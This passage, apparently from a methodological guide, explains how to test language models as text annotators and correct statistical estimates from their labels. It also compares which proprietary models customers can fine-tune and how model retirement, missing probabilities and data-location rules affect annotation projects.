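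The test can't show when a model is right and the annotators are wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their rules, the best possible annotator always returns the majority vote. If all three lawyers misread a clause in the same way, a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong.

### Can anyone tell the model apart?

He, Leng and colleagues published a related test in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (October 2025). It's a statistical version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine succeeds if people can't distinguish it from a person. The researcher computes Krippendorff's alpha for a group of annotators, then recomputes it with the model in place of one person. After repeating this for each person on many random resamples of the items, the researcher checks whether the average change in alpha is small enough to ignore. The margin for that change comes from the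 difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on two datasets. It passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed on judging the truth of political statements (p = 0.155). They conclude that models are better suited to matters of taste than to tasks that need knowledge.

The results only weakly support this. On the political statements, alpha barely changed, from 0.098 for the people to 0.100 with the model included. The equivalence test failed because the results were too variable, which doesn't show that the model behaved unlike a person. Replacing one of 43 people can't change the group's alpha much, and it fell only to 0.090 when He and colleagues substituted random labels.

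People also agreed very little on either task. Alpha for the film ratings was 0.20, and the model rated films from a list while playing an average viewer, which is very different from applying a codebook. The design also has a drawback for anyone who wants accurate labels, because a model that was more consistent than the people could raise alpha by more than the margin and fail the test as a result.

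### Checking the tests against known answers

Checking whether such tests make the right decision requires knowing the right answer, so Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, simulated annotators whose error rates they had set themselves. They also proposed a new test that draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's, and allows disagreement to rise by at most a tenth. Unlike the two earlier tests, it works when different people label different texts, as often happens in practice.

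With 200 texts, the new test accepted 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Both older tests accepted fewer of the more accurate models at the same rate of wrong acceptances. Omar and colleagues also checked their test on photographs of objects with independent correct labels, which people labelled correctly 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed, and all 36 less accurate combinations failed.

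They then ran 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the 201 pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open-weight model.

Passing the test means little when the human annotators hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Human alpha for the political statements that He and colleagues used is well below 0.2.

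A model's failures are informative when people agree with each other. On the Loneliness text dataset, human alpha was 0.90, and replacing one person in three with the best model lowered it to 0.61. That implies an agreement of roughly 0.47 between the model and each person. Ambiguous texts can't explain a gap of that size, because people agreed closely on the same texts.

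## How should a model be tested on the task it will do?

Comparing a model with human annotators shows whether it could take one person's place. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 20,000 supplier contracts give it the right to audit the supplier. It needs to know how often the model is right about those particular contracts, and what the errors would do to the total. To find out, it can have experts label a sample of the contracts and score the model against them, as follows:

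1. Write the codebook and try it out. People who know the subject label a few dozen texts, compare answers and rewrite any rule that they understood differently. Nakamura and colleagues suggest then running several models on further texts and reviewing those on which the models disagree, because they are the most likely to expose gaps in the rules.
2. Draw a random sample from the texts that the model will actually label. If the collection has distinct parts, sample each in proportion to its size. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), for example, linguists studying the verb *consider* did this for every combination of decade and genre.
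3. Have at least two experts label each text independently, without seeing the model's answer, which might sway them. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting models to specialist fields, recommends that experts discuss only selected cases afterwards. It also helps if they mark the words that decided the label. The linguists behind *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) struggled to judge labels for evaluative language because they didn't know which words the annotators had focused on.
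4. Set aside part of the labelled sample. Use the rest to choose a model and a prompt, and the part set aside for one final score. If ten prompts are all really 65% accurate, the best of them will score about 70% on 200 texts by luck alone, provided they fail on different texts. Prompts usually fail on many of the same texts, which makes the exaggeration smaller.
5. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings, and record them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that the owners of proprietary models may change them without notice.
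6. Score each label separately and read the errors. Tichý and colleagues did this for a task on English *-ing* clauses, where the best run disagreed with the gold labels on only 6 of 318 items. They found two wrong gold labels and 15 debatable ones.
7. Repeat the test when the model changes, on the same texts, so that the old and new versions can be compared item by item.

A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Tichý and colleagues varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels on repeated runs at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, but not at 2. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed completely at 1.5, largely because it no longer produced answers in a readable format.

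It also helps to read some raw answers before trusting a low score. One open-weight model scored only 32% on modernising old spellings because it wrote words such as "normalization" instead of the modern spelling. The model misunderstood what form the answer should take, so its score is very little evidence of whether it knows old spellings.

### How many texts?

If a model labels a random sample of *n* texts with accuracy *p*, the 95% margin of error is approximately

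1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model is 65% accurate on 200 test texts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 6.6 percentage points. Its accuracy on the whole collection could easily be anywhere from 58% to 72%.

| Texts in the sample | Margin at 65% accuracy | Margin at 80% accuracy | Margin at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.3 points | ±7.8 | ±4.3 |
| 200 | ±6.6 | ±5.5 | ±3.0 |
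| 500 | ±4.2 | ±3.5 | ±1.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±2.5 | ±1.4 |
| 2,000 | ±2.1 | ±1.8 | ±1.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many texts. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* recommends aiming for ±1 point, which requires 1,475 texts for a model that is 96% accurate. A model that is 65% accurate would require about 8,700, but few projects need such a precise estimate for a mediocre annotator. Small collections need fewer texts. For a collection of 5,000, the 1,475 falls to about 1,140.

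The score for a single label is less certain when few texts in the sample have that label. In the legal citation test by Demir and Canbaz, the best model's 70% recall on invalidated cases was measured on only 30 examples, so the true figure could plausibly be from 52% to 83%. A random sample would need about 10,000 texts to include 100 examples of a label that applies to 1% of them.

Users can find rare cases by checking fewer texts if they sample more heavily from those the model marked positive. They must record each text's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, or the label will look far more common than it is. The sample must also include some texts that the model marked negative, because any cases it missed are among them.

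### Comparing two models on the same texts

Suppose model A labels 130 of 200 texts correctly (65%) and model B labels 142 correctly (71%). Their margins of error overlap, and a test that treated the two scores as coming from separate samples would give p ≈ 0.20. But both models labelled the same texts, so it is possible to see exactly where they differed:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 122 | 8 |
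| **A wrong** | 20 | 50 |

*McNemar's test* leaves out the 172 texts on which both models were right or both were wrong, because they don't help determine which model is better. On the other 28, B was right 20 times and A eight times. If the models were equally accurate, each of these texts would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.036). This is reasonable evidence that B is better.

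The same two scores can also be inconclusive. If only B had been right on 42 texts and only A on 30, the totals would still be 142 and 130, but p would be about 0.2. The user therefore has to keep the individual answers, because published accuracy figures aren't enough to run the test.

The differences in accuracy that matter in practice are often too small to detect. If one model is right and the other wrong on 14% of texts, as in the table, a user needs about 440 labelled texts for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy, and about 2,700 for a 2-point difference. Models on a shortlist are often within two points of each other, so a user with a few hundred labelled texts usually can't tell which is more accurate and may as well choose the cheapest.

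Comparing more models also makes it more likely that one will look better than another by chance. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% threshold would still often produce at least one significant difference. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of pairs.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

How a model should be tested depends on how its labels will be used. If a lawyer will read every contract that the model flags, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but the lawyer never sees a contract that the model misses. Recall on that label then matters much more than overall accuracy. A model that misses a third of the audit rights could be useless, even if it is more accurate overall than a model that flags too many contracts but could be very useful.

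The model should also be compared with whoever would otherwise do the work. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* concludes that every new task needs its own check that the model beats non-experts with some training. For researchers who have expert annotators, the alternative annotator test is a formal way to compare the model with them.

Accuracy is a much less reliable guide when the labels are used in a statistical analysis. In September 2025, Baumann and colleagues tested whether a 90% accurate model's errors would cancel out across thousands of texts, giving roughly the right answer about the whole collection.

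The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey responses. They ran 18 models with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then listed 2,361 comparisons that someone might make with these labels, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely than others to treat content moderation as a problem. For each comparison, they ran one regression on the human labels and others on the models' labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

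There are three ways to get the conclusion wrong. GPT-4o, the best of the models, had these error rates:

- It found a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none.
- It missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show.
- It reversed another 4% of them, so that the wrong group came out higher.

Baumann and colleagues add the three rates and halve the total to get an overall risk, which was 31% for GPT-4o. Even when GPT-4o correctly identified a real difference and its direction, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

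On one yes-or-no task with 489 essays, some combinations of model and prompt reached a weighted F1 of 93% and still had a risk of 50%. This could happen if "yes" is rare. A model can then miss most of the "yes" essays, which wipes out the differences between groups, and keep a high weighted F1 because the common label dominates the score. If its labels never show a difference, it makes no false discoveries but misses every real one, which gives a risk of exactly 50% under the formula.

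Task performance explained little about which conclusions were wrong. Everything the researchers measured, including the task, the model, its F1 and the prompt style, accounted for only 15% of the variation. F1 contributed about 8% of that 15%, and prompt style less than 1%. Errors were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05.

The 31% figure can include cases where the human and model labels lead to almost the same estimate. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's labels give p = 0.06, that counts as a wrong conclusion even though the two estimates may barely differ. Some of the risk also comes from limited data. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the risk was still about 20%, because a sample of that size often misses differences that the full dataset shows. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier. The study is strong evidence that a good F1 doesn't guarantee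 a sound conclusion, but weaker evidence of how often a current model would mislead a careful user.

It also gives a strong reason to fix the model and the prompt before looking at the results. In 94% of the comparisons with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result could report a false effect without meaning to cheat.

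### When errors depend on what is being studied

Errors do the most damage when they are more common in one of the groups being compared. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Conservative manifestos contain a higher share of right-wing statements on the economy than Labour ones, and the true share is 30% for both. The model finds 90% of the right-wing sentences in each party's manifestos, but it more often mislabels other sentences as right-wing when they sound Conservative, so it reports a higher share for the Conservatives.

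| | Conservative | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that are right-wing | 30% | 30% |
| Right-wing sentences the model finds | 90% | 90% |
| Other sentences it wrongly marks | 15% | 5% |
| Sentences the model marks in total | 37.5% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 93.5% |

The model is 90% accurate overall, but its labels show a false 7-point difference between the parties. With 5,000 sentences from each party, that difference would be more than seven times its standard error, and labelling more sentences would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

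If the model had wrongly marked 5% of the other sentences for both parties, it would have reported 30.5% for each, correctly showing no difference. Errors that don't depend on the group usually make real differences look smaller. With true shares of 40% and 20%, the model would report 39% and 22%, a gap of 17 points instead of 20. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also distinguishes errors that depend on the group from those that don't, and notes that standard methods can correct the latter.

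High overall accuracy doesn't ensure that conclusions drawn from a model's labels are reliable. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the automatic labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on those labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Correcting the result with expert labels

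It is often possible to correct the total without correcting the individual labels. In the contract example, suppose the model finds an audit right in 30% of all 20,000 contracts. Experts label a random subset of 500. In that subset, the model marks 32% and the experts mark 25%, so the model seems to overstate the share by 7 points. The corrected estimate is

30% + (25% − 32%) = 23%

Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. The experts' figure of 25% is also unbiased, but the model marked a slightly larger share of contracts in the subset (32%) than in the whole collection (30%). This suggests that contracts with audit rights happened to be slightly overrepresented in the subset, and the corrected estimate adjusts for this.

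The gain in precision depends on how closely the model and the experts agree. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas for calculating it. Suppose the model and the experts both marked 110 of the 500 contracts, so that they agreed on 87% of the subset. The choices are then:

| Method | Estimated share | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels on all 20,000 contracts | 30% | ±0.6 points |
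| Experts' labels on 500 contracts | 25% | ±3.8 |
| Corrected estimate | 23% | ±3.2 |
| Corrected estimate with the best weight | 23.7% | ±2.8 |

The uncorrected estimate has by far the smallest margin but is probably wrong by several points. The last row uses a refinement that multiplies the model's contribution by 0.63, the weight that gives the smallest margin. Experts working without the model would need to label about 940 contracts to match the precision of this refined estimate.

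*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and colleagues developed, extends the idea to regressions. A small statistical model first learns to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other information, such as the supplier's country. If no expert checked a contract, the prediction stands. If an expert did, the method adds the expert's correction multiplied by 40, because experts checked one contract in 40. For example, if the prediction was 0.8 and the expert found no audit right, the contract's value becomes

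0.8 + 40 × (0 − 0.8) = −31.2

This number is not meaningful for a single contract, but the values average to the right share over the whole collection. The company can use these values in a regression to find out, for instance, whether contracts with foreign suppliers are less likely to include an audit right.

Neither method requires an accurate model. Poor labels widen the margin, but they don't bias the result. The methods do require the following:

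- Experts must label a random sample, and the user must know each text's chance of selection, which can't be zero. The chances need not be equal, so experts can check rare or doubtful cases more often.
- The labelled texts must come from the collection under study. A correction based on this year's contracts may not hold for next year's.
- The model's labels must not depend on the experts' labels for the same texts. If the company chose its prompt by its score on those 500 contracts, the model will probably do better on them than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.
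- The expert labels must be right. If the experts consistently overlook an unusual kind of audit clause, the corrected estimate will leave it out too.

### What the correction costs

Testing mainly takes up experts' time. By Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb, a model reduces the number of expert labels needed by about R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between the model's labels and the experts' labels. This assumes that the whole collection is much larger than the labelled subset. In the contract example, R² is 0.48, so the model saves about half the experts' work.

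A highly accurate model doesn't always save many expert labels. The model in the earlier example finds 90% of the texts with a label and wrongly marks 2% of the others. Its R² is 0.80 if the label applies to 30% of the texts but only 0.27 if it applies to 1%, although the model is more accurate when the label is rare. Rare labels therefore need many expert labels even with a good model.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests having experts label 5–10% of the texts. Precision depends mostly on the number of expert labels, so a percentage is not a very good guide. For 1,000 texts, 5–10% is only 50 to 100 labels, but for a million it is at least 50,000, far more than most studies need. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found that correction methods became unstable with fewer than 200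 expert labels.

It is less clear whether correction is better than using the expert labels alone. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues compared the options on four datasets with four automatic annotators, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, both correction methods came closer than the expert-labelled subset alone to the result of labelling everything by hand. Design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

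Baumann and colleagues were more pessimistic. One of the correction methods they tested brought the rate of false discoveries down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 expert labels. But correcting the estimates raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points, compared with mixing expert and model labels without correction. With 1,000 expert labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk.

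The two studies disagree partly because Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the right values, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance. Correction also helps little when the model and the experts rarely agree. In one experiment in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the models' preferences were only weakly correlated with people's, and the standard weighted correction improved the estimates only slightly.

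The method would probably be more efficient if the model returned probabilities. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping a model's full set of probabilities instead of only its top label affects how precise the corrected result is. If the model returns only "yes", a contract it rates 51% likely to contain an audit right gets the same label as one it rates 99% likely.

A sensible approach is to have experts label a few hundred randomly chosen texts, use the correction if R² is high, and rely on the expert labels alone if it is close to zero. The company should set the threshold before seeing the estimates, so it can't choose the method whose answer it prefers.

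### Can someone else's test be a substitute?

Testing a model this way takes expert time. The easiest existing tests to find are published domain benchmarks, such as sets of medical or legal exam questions. They can help rule out a model that lacks basic knowledge of the field, but they usually cover a whole profession, and many use multiple-choice questions. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, found that changing the order of the answer options on the general benchmark MMLU changed the ranking of the models.

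The same researchers propose generating a benchmark from the user's own texts, without experts or another language model. It works as follows:

1. Software extracts about 300 key terms from summaries of the documents, such as "reinforcement learning".
2. It finds sentences in the full documents that are close in meaning to each term.
3. It picks out words that are typical of those sentences, such as "replay" and "policy".
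4. It cuts off each sentence just before one of these words, and the model has to predict what comes next.

One kind of benchmark tests how well a model predicts the next word in a document. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "the use of an Experience", and the correct next word is "Replay". The score depends on how high the model ranks the correct word among all the words it could produce. A company can make a new benchmark from unpublished documents at any time, so the models can't have seen the answers in training.

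Sharma and colleagues tested the method on research papers about artificial intelligence. Across six models, the scores correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99) with scores on 281 similar items that the team had written by hand from a textbook. For papers in physics, biology and economics, the team compared the scores only with those on a benchmark written by Claude, and the correlations were also strong. All the models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

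The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because both benchmarks test how well a model completes sentences, not how well it applies a codebook. Models further trained to follow instructions generally scored worse than the original versions, although annotation requires following instructions. A user who chose by this benchmark could therefore pick the worse annotator. The method also needs the model's ranking of possible next words, which the owners of proprietary models often don't provide in full.

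This kind of benchmark is most useful for choosing an open-weight model to train further on specialist texts, where knowing the vocabulary helps. It can't show whether the model can correctly identify which clauses count as audit rights.

Results that other researchers have shared for a similar labelling task are usually the best substitute for running one's own test. Tichý and colleagues publish their prompts, settings, scores and costs on a website, so someone planning to tag parts of speech in old letters, for example, can see which models have done well on similar work and roughly what they cost. The cost per label ranges from about $0.00002 to $0.28, so checking these results first can save a good deal of money on models that are unlikely to be worth testing.

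Tichý and colleagues warn that their tasks are unlikely to match the texts and categories of most other projects, and that their results aren't a general ranking. A model's owner can also retire it before anyone tries it on a new task. Shared results can help someone choose three or four models to test, but the expert labels for correcting an estimate must come from the texts under study.

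## What is lost when a proprietary model cannot be fine-tuned?

Expert labels can train a model as well as test it. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until it labels texts more as the experts did. The owner of a proprietary model decides whether customers can fine-tune it, and no owner of a leading model currently allows this for its strongest model. Without fine-tuning, customers lose the most direct way to teach a model an unwritten convention. They also depend on the owner for how long a version stays available, whether they can see the model's probabilities, and where their texts go.

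### How fine-tuning teaches a convention

*Supervised fine-tuning* needs a file of examples, each of which pairs a prompt and a text with the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and those labels, as Google Cloud describes it. The steps are roughly these:

1. The model reads an example and gives each possible answer a probability.
2. The software calculates the *loss*, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
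3. It works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes those changes.
4. It repeats this for all the examples, usually several times over, and regularly measures the loss on other examples that it doesn't train on. If that second loss starts to rise while the first keeps falling, the model is memorising the examples and training should stop.

Suppose an FOMC sentence mentions "price stability" next to "sustained growth", which makes it hawkish under the 2023 codebook, but the model gives "hawkish" a probability of only 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. If a fine-tuning update raises the probability to 0.3, the loss falls to 1.20, and similar sentences become more likely to get the same label. After enough such updates, the model follows the rule even if the prompt never states it.

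A codebook covers the cases its writers thought of, whereas a thousand labelled texts show how annotators decided in practice. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, fine-tuning can also use more examples than fit in a prompt, and it allows shorter prompts. The 3,910-word codebook that Halterman and Keith studied is about 5,000 tokens long (a *token* is a word or part of a word). Labelling 100,000 sentences with it means sending roughly 500 million tokens of instructions, although providers may charge less for repeated text.

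Providers give different advice on how many examples to use for fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten, which is too few to make a noticeable difference, and recommends starting with 50 good ones and preferably having hundreds or thousands. Google Cloud suggests 100 or more. This advice is for fine-tuning in general, and labelling can need more examples, especially if some labels are rare. Microsoft also warns that a large amount of unsorted internal data can make a model worse.

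Changing every weight in a large model is expensive, so Microsoft uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), and Google uses it for reinforcement tuning. A model's weights sit in large tables. LoRA leaves each original table *W* alone and learns a correction to it, the product of two much smaller tables:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the correction holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. The provider can then store a small correction for each customer and keep a single copy of the original model. But the correction only works with that original, so a tuned model becomes unusable if its base model is no longer available.

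*Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses reinforcement learning, as Wang and Heckel's experiments did, so it rewards the model for good answers instead of showing it the correct ones. In Google Cloud's version, a program scores each attempt, including the reasoning before the answer, between −1 and 1. For annotation, the program can compare the answer with the gold label and penalise some errors more than others. A lawyer checking precedents might give −1 for missing an invalidated case and −0.2 for a false alarm.

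Google recommends supervised tuning for classification and reinforcement tuning for complex rules and multi-step reasoning. Reinforcement tuning often needs only a few dozen to a few hundred texts. OpenAI suggests using it for diagnosis and for finding relevant passages in case law, but requires that experts agree on the ideal answer. That condition is hard to meet for a label such as "emotive rhetoric", on which Nakamura and colleagues' students agreed no better than chance.

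Fine-tuning is less suited to adding a whole field of knowledge. In 2024 OpenAI reported that Harvey, a legal software company, had tried prompts, document retrieval and fine-tuning before the two companies built a custom model for case law. Organisations that succeed with custom models often have millions of examples. Few annotation projects have that many, but they usually need to teach the model a convention rather than a subject.

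### Which proprietary models can customers tune?

The table shows the main proprietary text models that customers of four large services can tune. Its sources are OpenAI's and Microsoft's documentation, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The Amazon list is from July 2026.

| Service | Models | Who can tune them |
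|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Existing active customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini | Existing customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 (reinforcement tuning only) | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.8 Flash | Customers generally |
| Amazon | Several of its own Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku | Customers generally, in one US region per model |

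OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. On 14 January it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and every tuned version of them, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 at the start of January will have less than two weeks to use the result.

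Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and is keeping the tuned ones available for longer. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the last day for tuned GPT-4o models. Microsoft's later schedule extends this to October 2027, a year after the base model's retirement. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 had moved out of preview, though customers still need approval. Microsoft charges by the hour to keep a tuned model deployed, even when nobody is using it, and deletes a deployment after 15 idle days, although the customer can deploy the model again.

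Google has been making more of its models tunable. Supervised tuning became generally available for the three older Gemini models in the table on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, 11 weeks after that model's general release. Google Cloud released four Gemini 4 models in October and November but had not announced tuning for any of them by 23 November. Given the delay for 3.8 Flash, tuning could still follow. Customers need Google's cloud platform to tune Gemini models. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the separate service for developers lost its last tunable model in May 2025.

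Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model on Amazon's list, dates from March 2024. So customers of these four services can't fine-tune the strongest current model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Being unable to fine-tune a proprietary model matters less for annotation than it may seem, because customers can now tune Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest median score in Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison. The loss is greatest for people whose employer has approved a single provider or whose task needs a model that only its developer can train.

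Tuning Gemini 3.8 Flash could also help explain why the models failed on the empathy task. If training it on a few hundred labelled replies, presented exactly as in the 2023 prompt, raised its score close to RoBERTa's, the untuned models must have been missing the annotators' convention. If the score barely moved, the prompt would more likely be the cause.

### Why OpenAI closed its tuning service

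OpenAI told developers in an email that models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", it wrote, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. The email appears in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), an article on the website of the software company Tessl. A year earlier, OpenAI had told businesses that a fine-tuned model was like a tailored suit rather than one bought off the peg.

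Some practitioners Sawers quotes agree with the decision, but not because fine-tuning fails. The consultant Rinat Abdullin thinks it works but is too expensive, slow and risky compared with better prompts and quality checks. Laurie Voss, who works for a company that monitors AI systems, says a few firms with specialist teams are training models more than ever, while most others leave the model unchanged and adjust the prompts, tools and tests around it.

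Developers who relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning service objected to losing it. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one asked what to do about work specific to a profession, saying that general models were never accurate enough for every profession. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once its base model was retired. It will be, unless the tuned model has already earned it back. Google's customers had a similar problem earlier in the year. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production faced its shutdown in June, with no tunable successor at the time.

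*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) raises a more general objection. Developers train their models for a handful of uses, mostly coding, and for their own *harness*, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. This may make the models less adaptable just as customers lose the means to adapt them. That would be a serious problem if Epoch AI's "contingent" explanation of benchmark scores is right and models improve mainly at what their developers work on.

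Neither OpenAI's email nor the complaints include measurements of labelling. The evidence on annotation partly supports each side, since better instruction-following helps only when someone can write the instruction. The coding of outpatient notes improved greatly once the prompt described local practice, which fits OpenAI's case, but newer models did no better on empathy than older ones.

### Models that disappear

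A provider can also withdraw a model that the customer never wanted to change. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. GPT-5 received six months' notice and is due to be retired on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 received three months' notice, although they were generally available. On Microsoft's schedule, many newer models last about a year, including GPT-5.5, which runs from April 2026 to April 2027. Requests to a model that Microsoft has retired return an error.

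Published annotation studies become hard to repeat when a provider retires the model they used. Baumann and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and Calderon and colleagues all tested GPT-4o, which will be unavailable through OpenAI's standard service from mid-January 2027. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but few academics trying to replicate a study could justify buying it. If researchers publish their texts, prompts, raw answers and labels, others can check the labels against new expert ones and repeat the statistics, but they can't apply the same model to new texts. They can with an open-weight model, as long as somebody has kept a copy of the weights.

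Replacing a retired model can also create a false trend in a project that runs for years. Suppose 10% of a company's contracts include an audit right, both this year and next. The old model finds 90% of them and wrongly marks 5% of the other contracts, so it marks 13.5% of all contracts. Its replacement finds 95% and wrongly marks 2%, so it marks 11.3%. The measured share falls by 2.2 points, although the true share has not changed and the new model makes fewer errors of both kinds.

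The company would notice this if it had both models label the same contracts before the old one was retired, as OpenAI advises customers to do before switching. Correcting each year's total with that year's expert labels would also make the change of model matter much less.

According to news.baeke.info (2026), Microsoft's standard deployments move to a newer model automatically unless the customer has turned this off, in which case they stop working when the old model retires. Microsoft promised at least 30 days' notice of such upgrades for preview models in 2025, but a researcher who misses the notice could end up with a dataset annotated partly by each model. Readers of a paper can identify the model from a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", but not from "gpt-chat-latest", which can refer to different models over time.

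Customers can check for unannounced changes to a model by relabelling a fixed set of texts at intervals. If the labels from two runs on the same day differ on about four of 200 texts, and labels from a run a month later differ from the earlier ones on 15, something has probably changed.

### Missing probabilities

Before writing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. For a yes-or-no label, these probabilities would show whether the model was nearly certain or close to undecided. But Ibrahim and Zaki found in September 2026 that none of the 19 language models they used returned usable token probabilities through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers.

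If the model gave probabilities, a lawyer who must not miss audit rights could flag every contract that it rates above 20%, instead of only those above 50%. The lawyer could choose that threshold using a sample that experts had labelled, and change it later without running the model again.

When a model doesn't return probabilities, the usual substitute is to ask it how confident it is, as Ibrahim and Zaki did. The decision model Jev, which returns probabilities directly, had a median gap of about 16 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. That was smaller than the gap for 16 of the 19 language models, but three Claude models had smaller gaps than Jev. A strong model's stated confidence can therefore replace the missing probabilities well, but it needs checking on each task, as Opus 5's overconfidence on empathy showed.

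The gap comes from the services as much as from the models. Several of the 19 models were open-weight, such as Llama and Gemma, and anyone who runs those on their own computers can read the probabilities directly.

### Texts that cannot leave the building

Some texts cannot be sent to an outside company at all. A contract can contain a confidentiality clause, a hospital may have rules about patient records, and an archive may lend its documents on condition that nobody copies them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) promised that the company would never share customers' business data or use it to train other models. Such a promise limits what the provider does with a text but doesn't give the customer permission to send it.

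The location of a tuning job can also matter. Microsoft offers three kinds of tuning job. The standard one keeps the data in the customer's chosen region. A cheaper one copies the data and the tuned weights to wherever the training takes place, and another discounted one, which uses idle machines, doesn't guarantee a location. A hospital that must keep its records in one country would therefore probably have to pay the highest price. For Gemini 3 models, Google Cloud runs tuning jobs in the United States and the European Union, and lets customers control the encryption keys for their tuned models.

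Fine-tuning can reduce how often sensitive examples leave the organisation. OpenAI points out that customers upload the examples once for training and don't have to include them in every request. Without fine-tuning, a user who wants to show the model examples of clinical notes has to send real ones with each new text or invent substitutes. With or without fine-tuning, the texts that need labels go to the provider, so an organisation that can't send them needs a model that runs on its own computers, however good the proprietary ones are.

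## How far can instructions, examples and checks make up for fine-tuning?

A user who can't change a model's weights can still change the prompt, check the answers or send some of them elsewhere. Describing how each dataset's coders worked was enough to raise Claude Opus 4.8's scores sharply on outpatient notes, whereas having models reason for longer or discuss their answers helped little. Experiments on other tasks mostly follow the same pattern, in which a method helps little unless it gives the model new information about how the experts decide. The best of these methods can beat a small fine-tuned model when labelled texts are scarce, but fine-tuning still tends to do better when there are thousands of labelled texts.

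### Rewriting the codebook around hard cases

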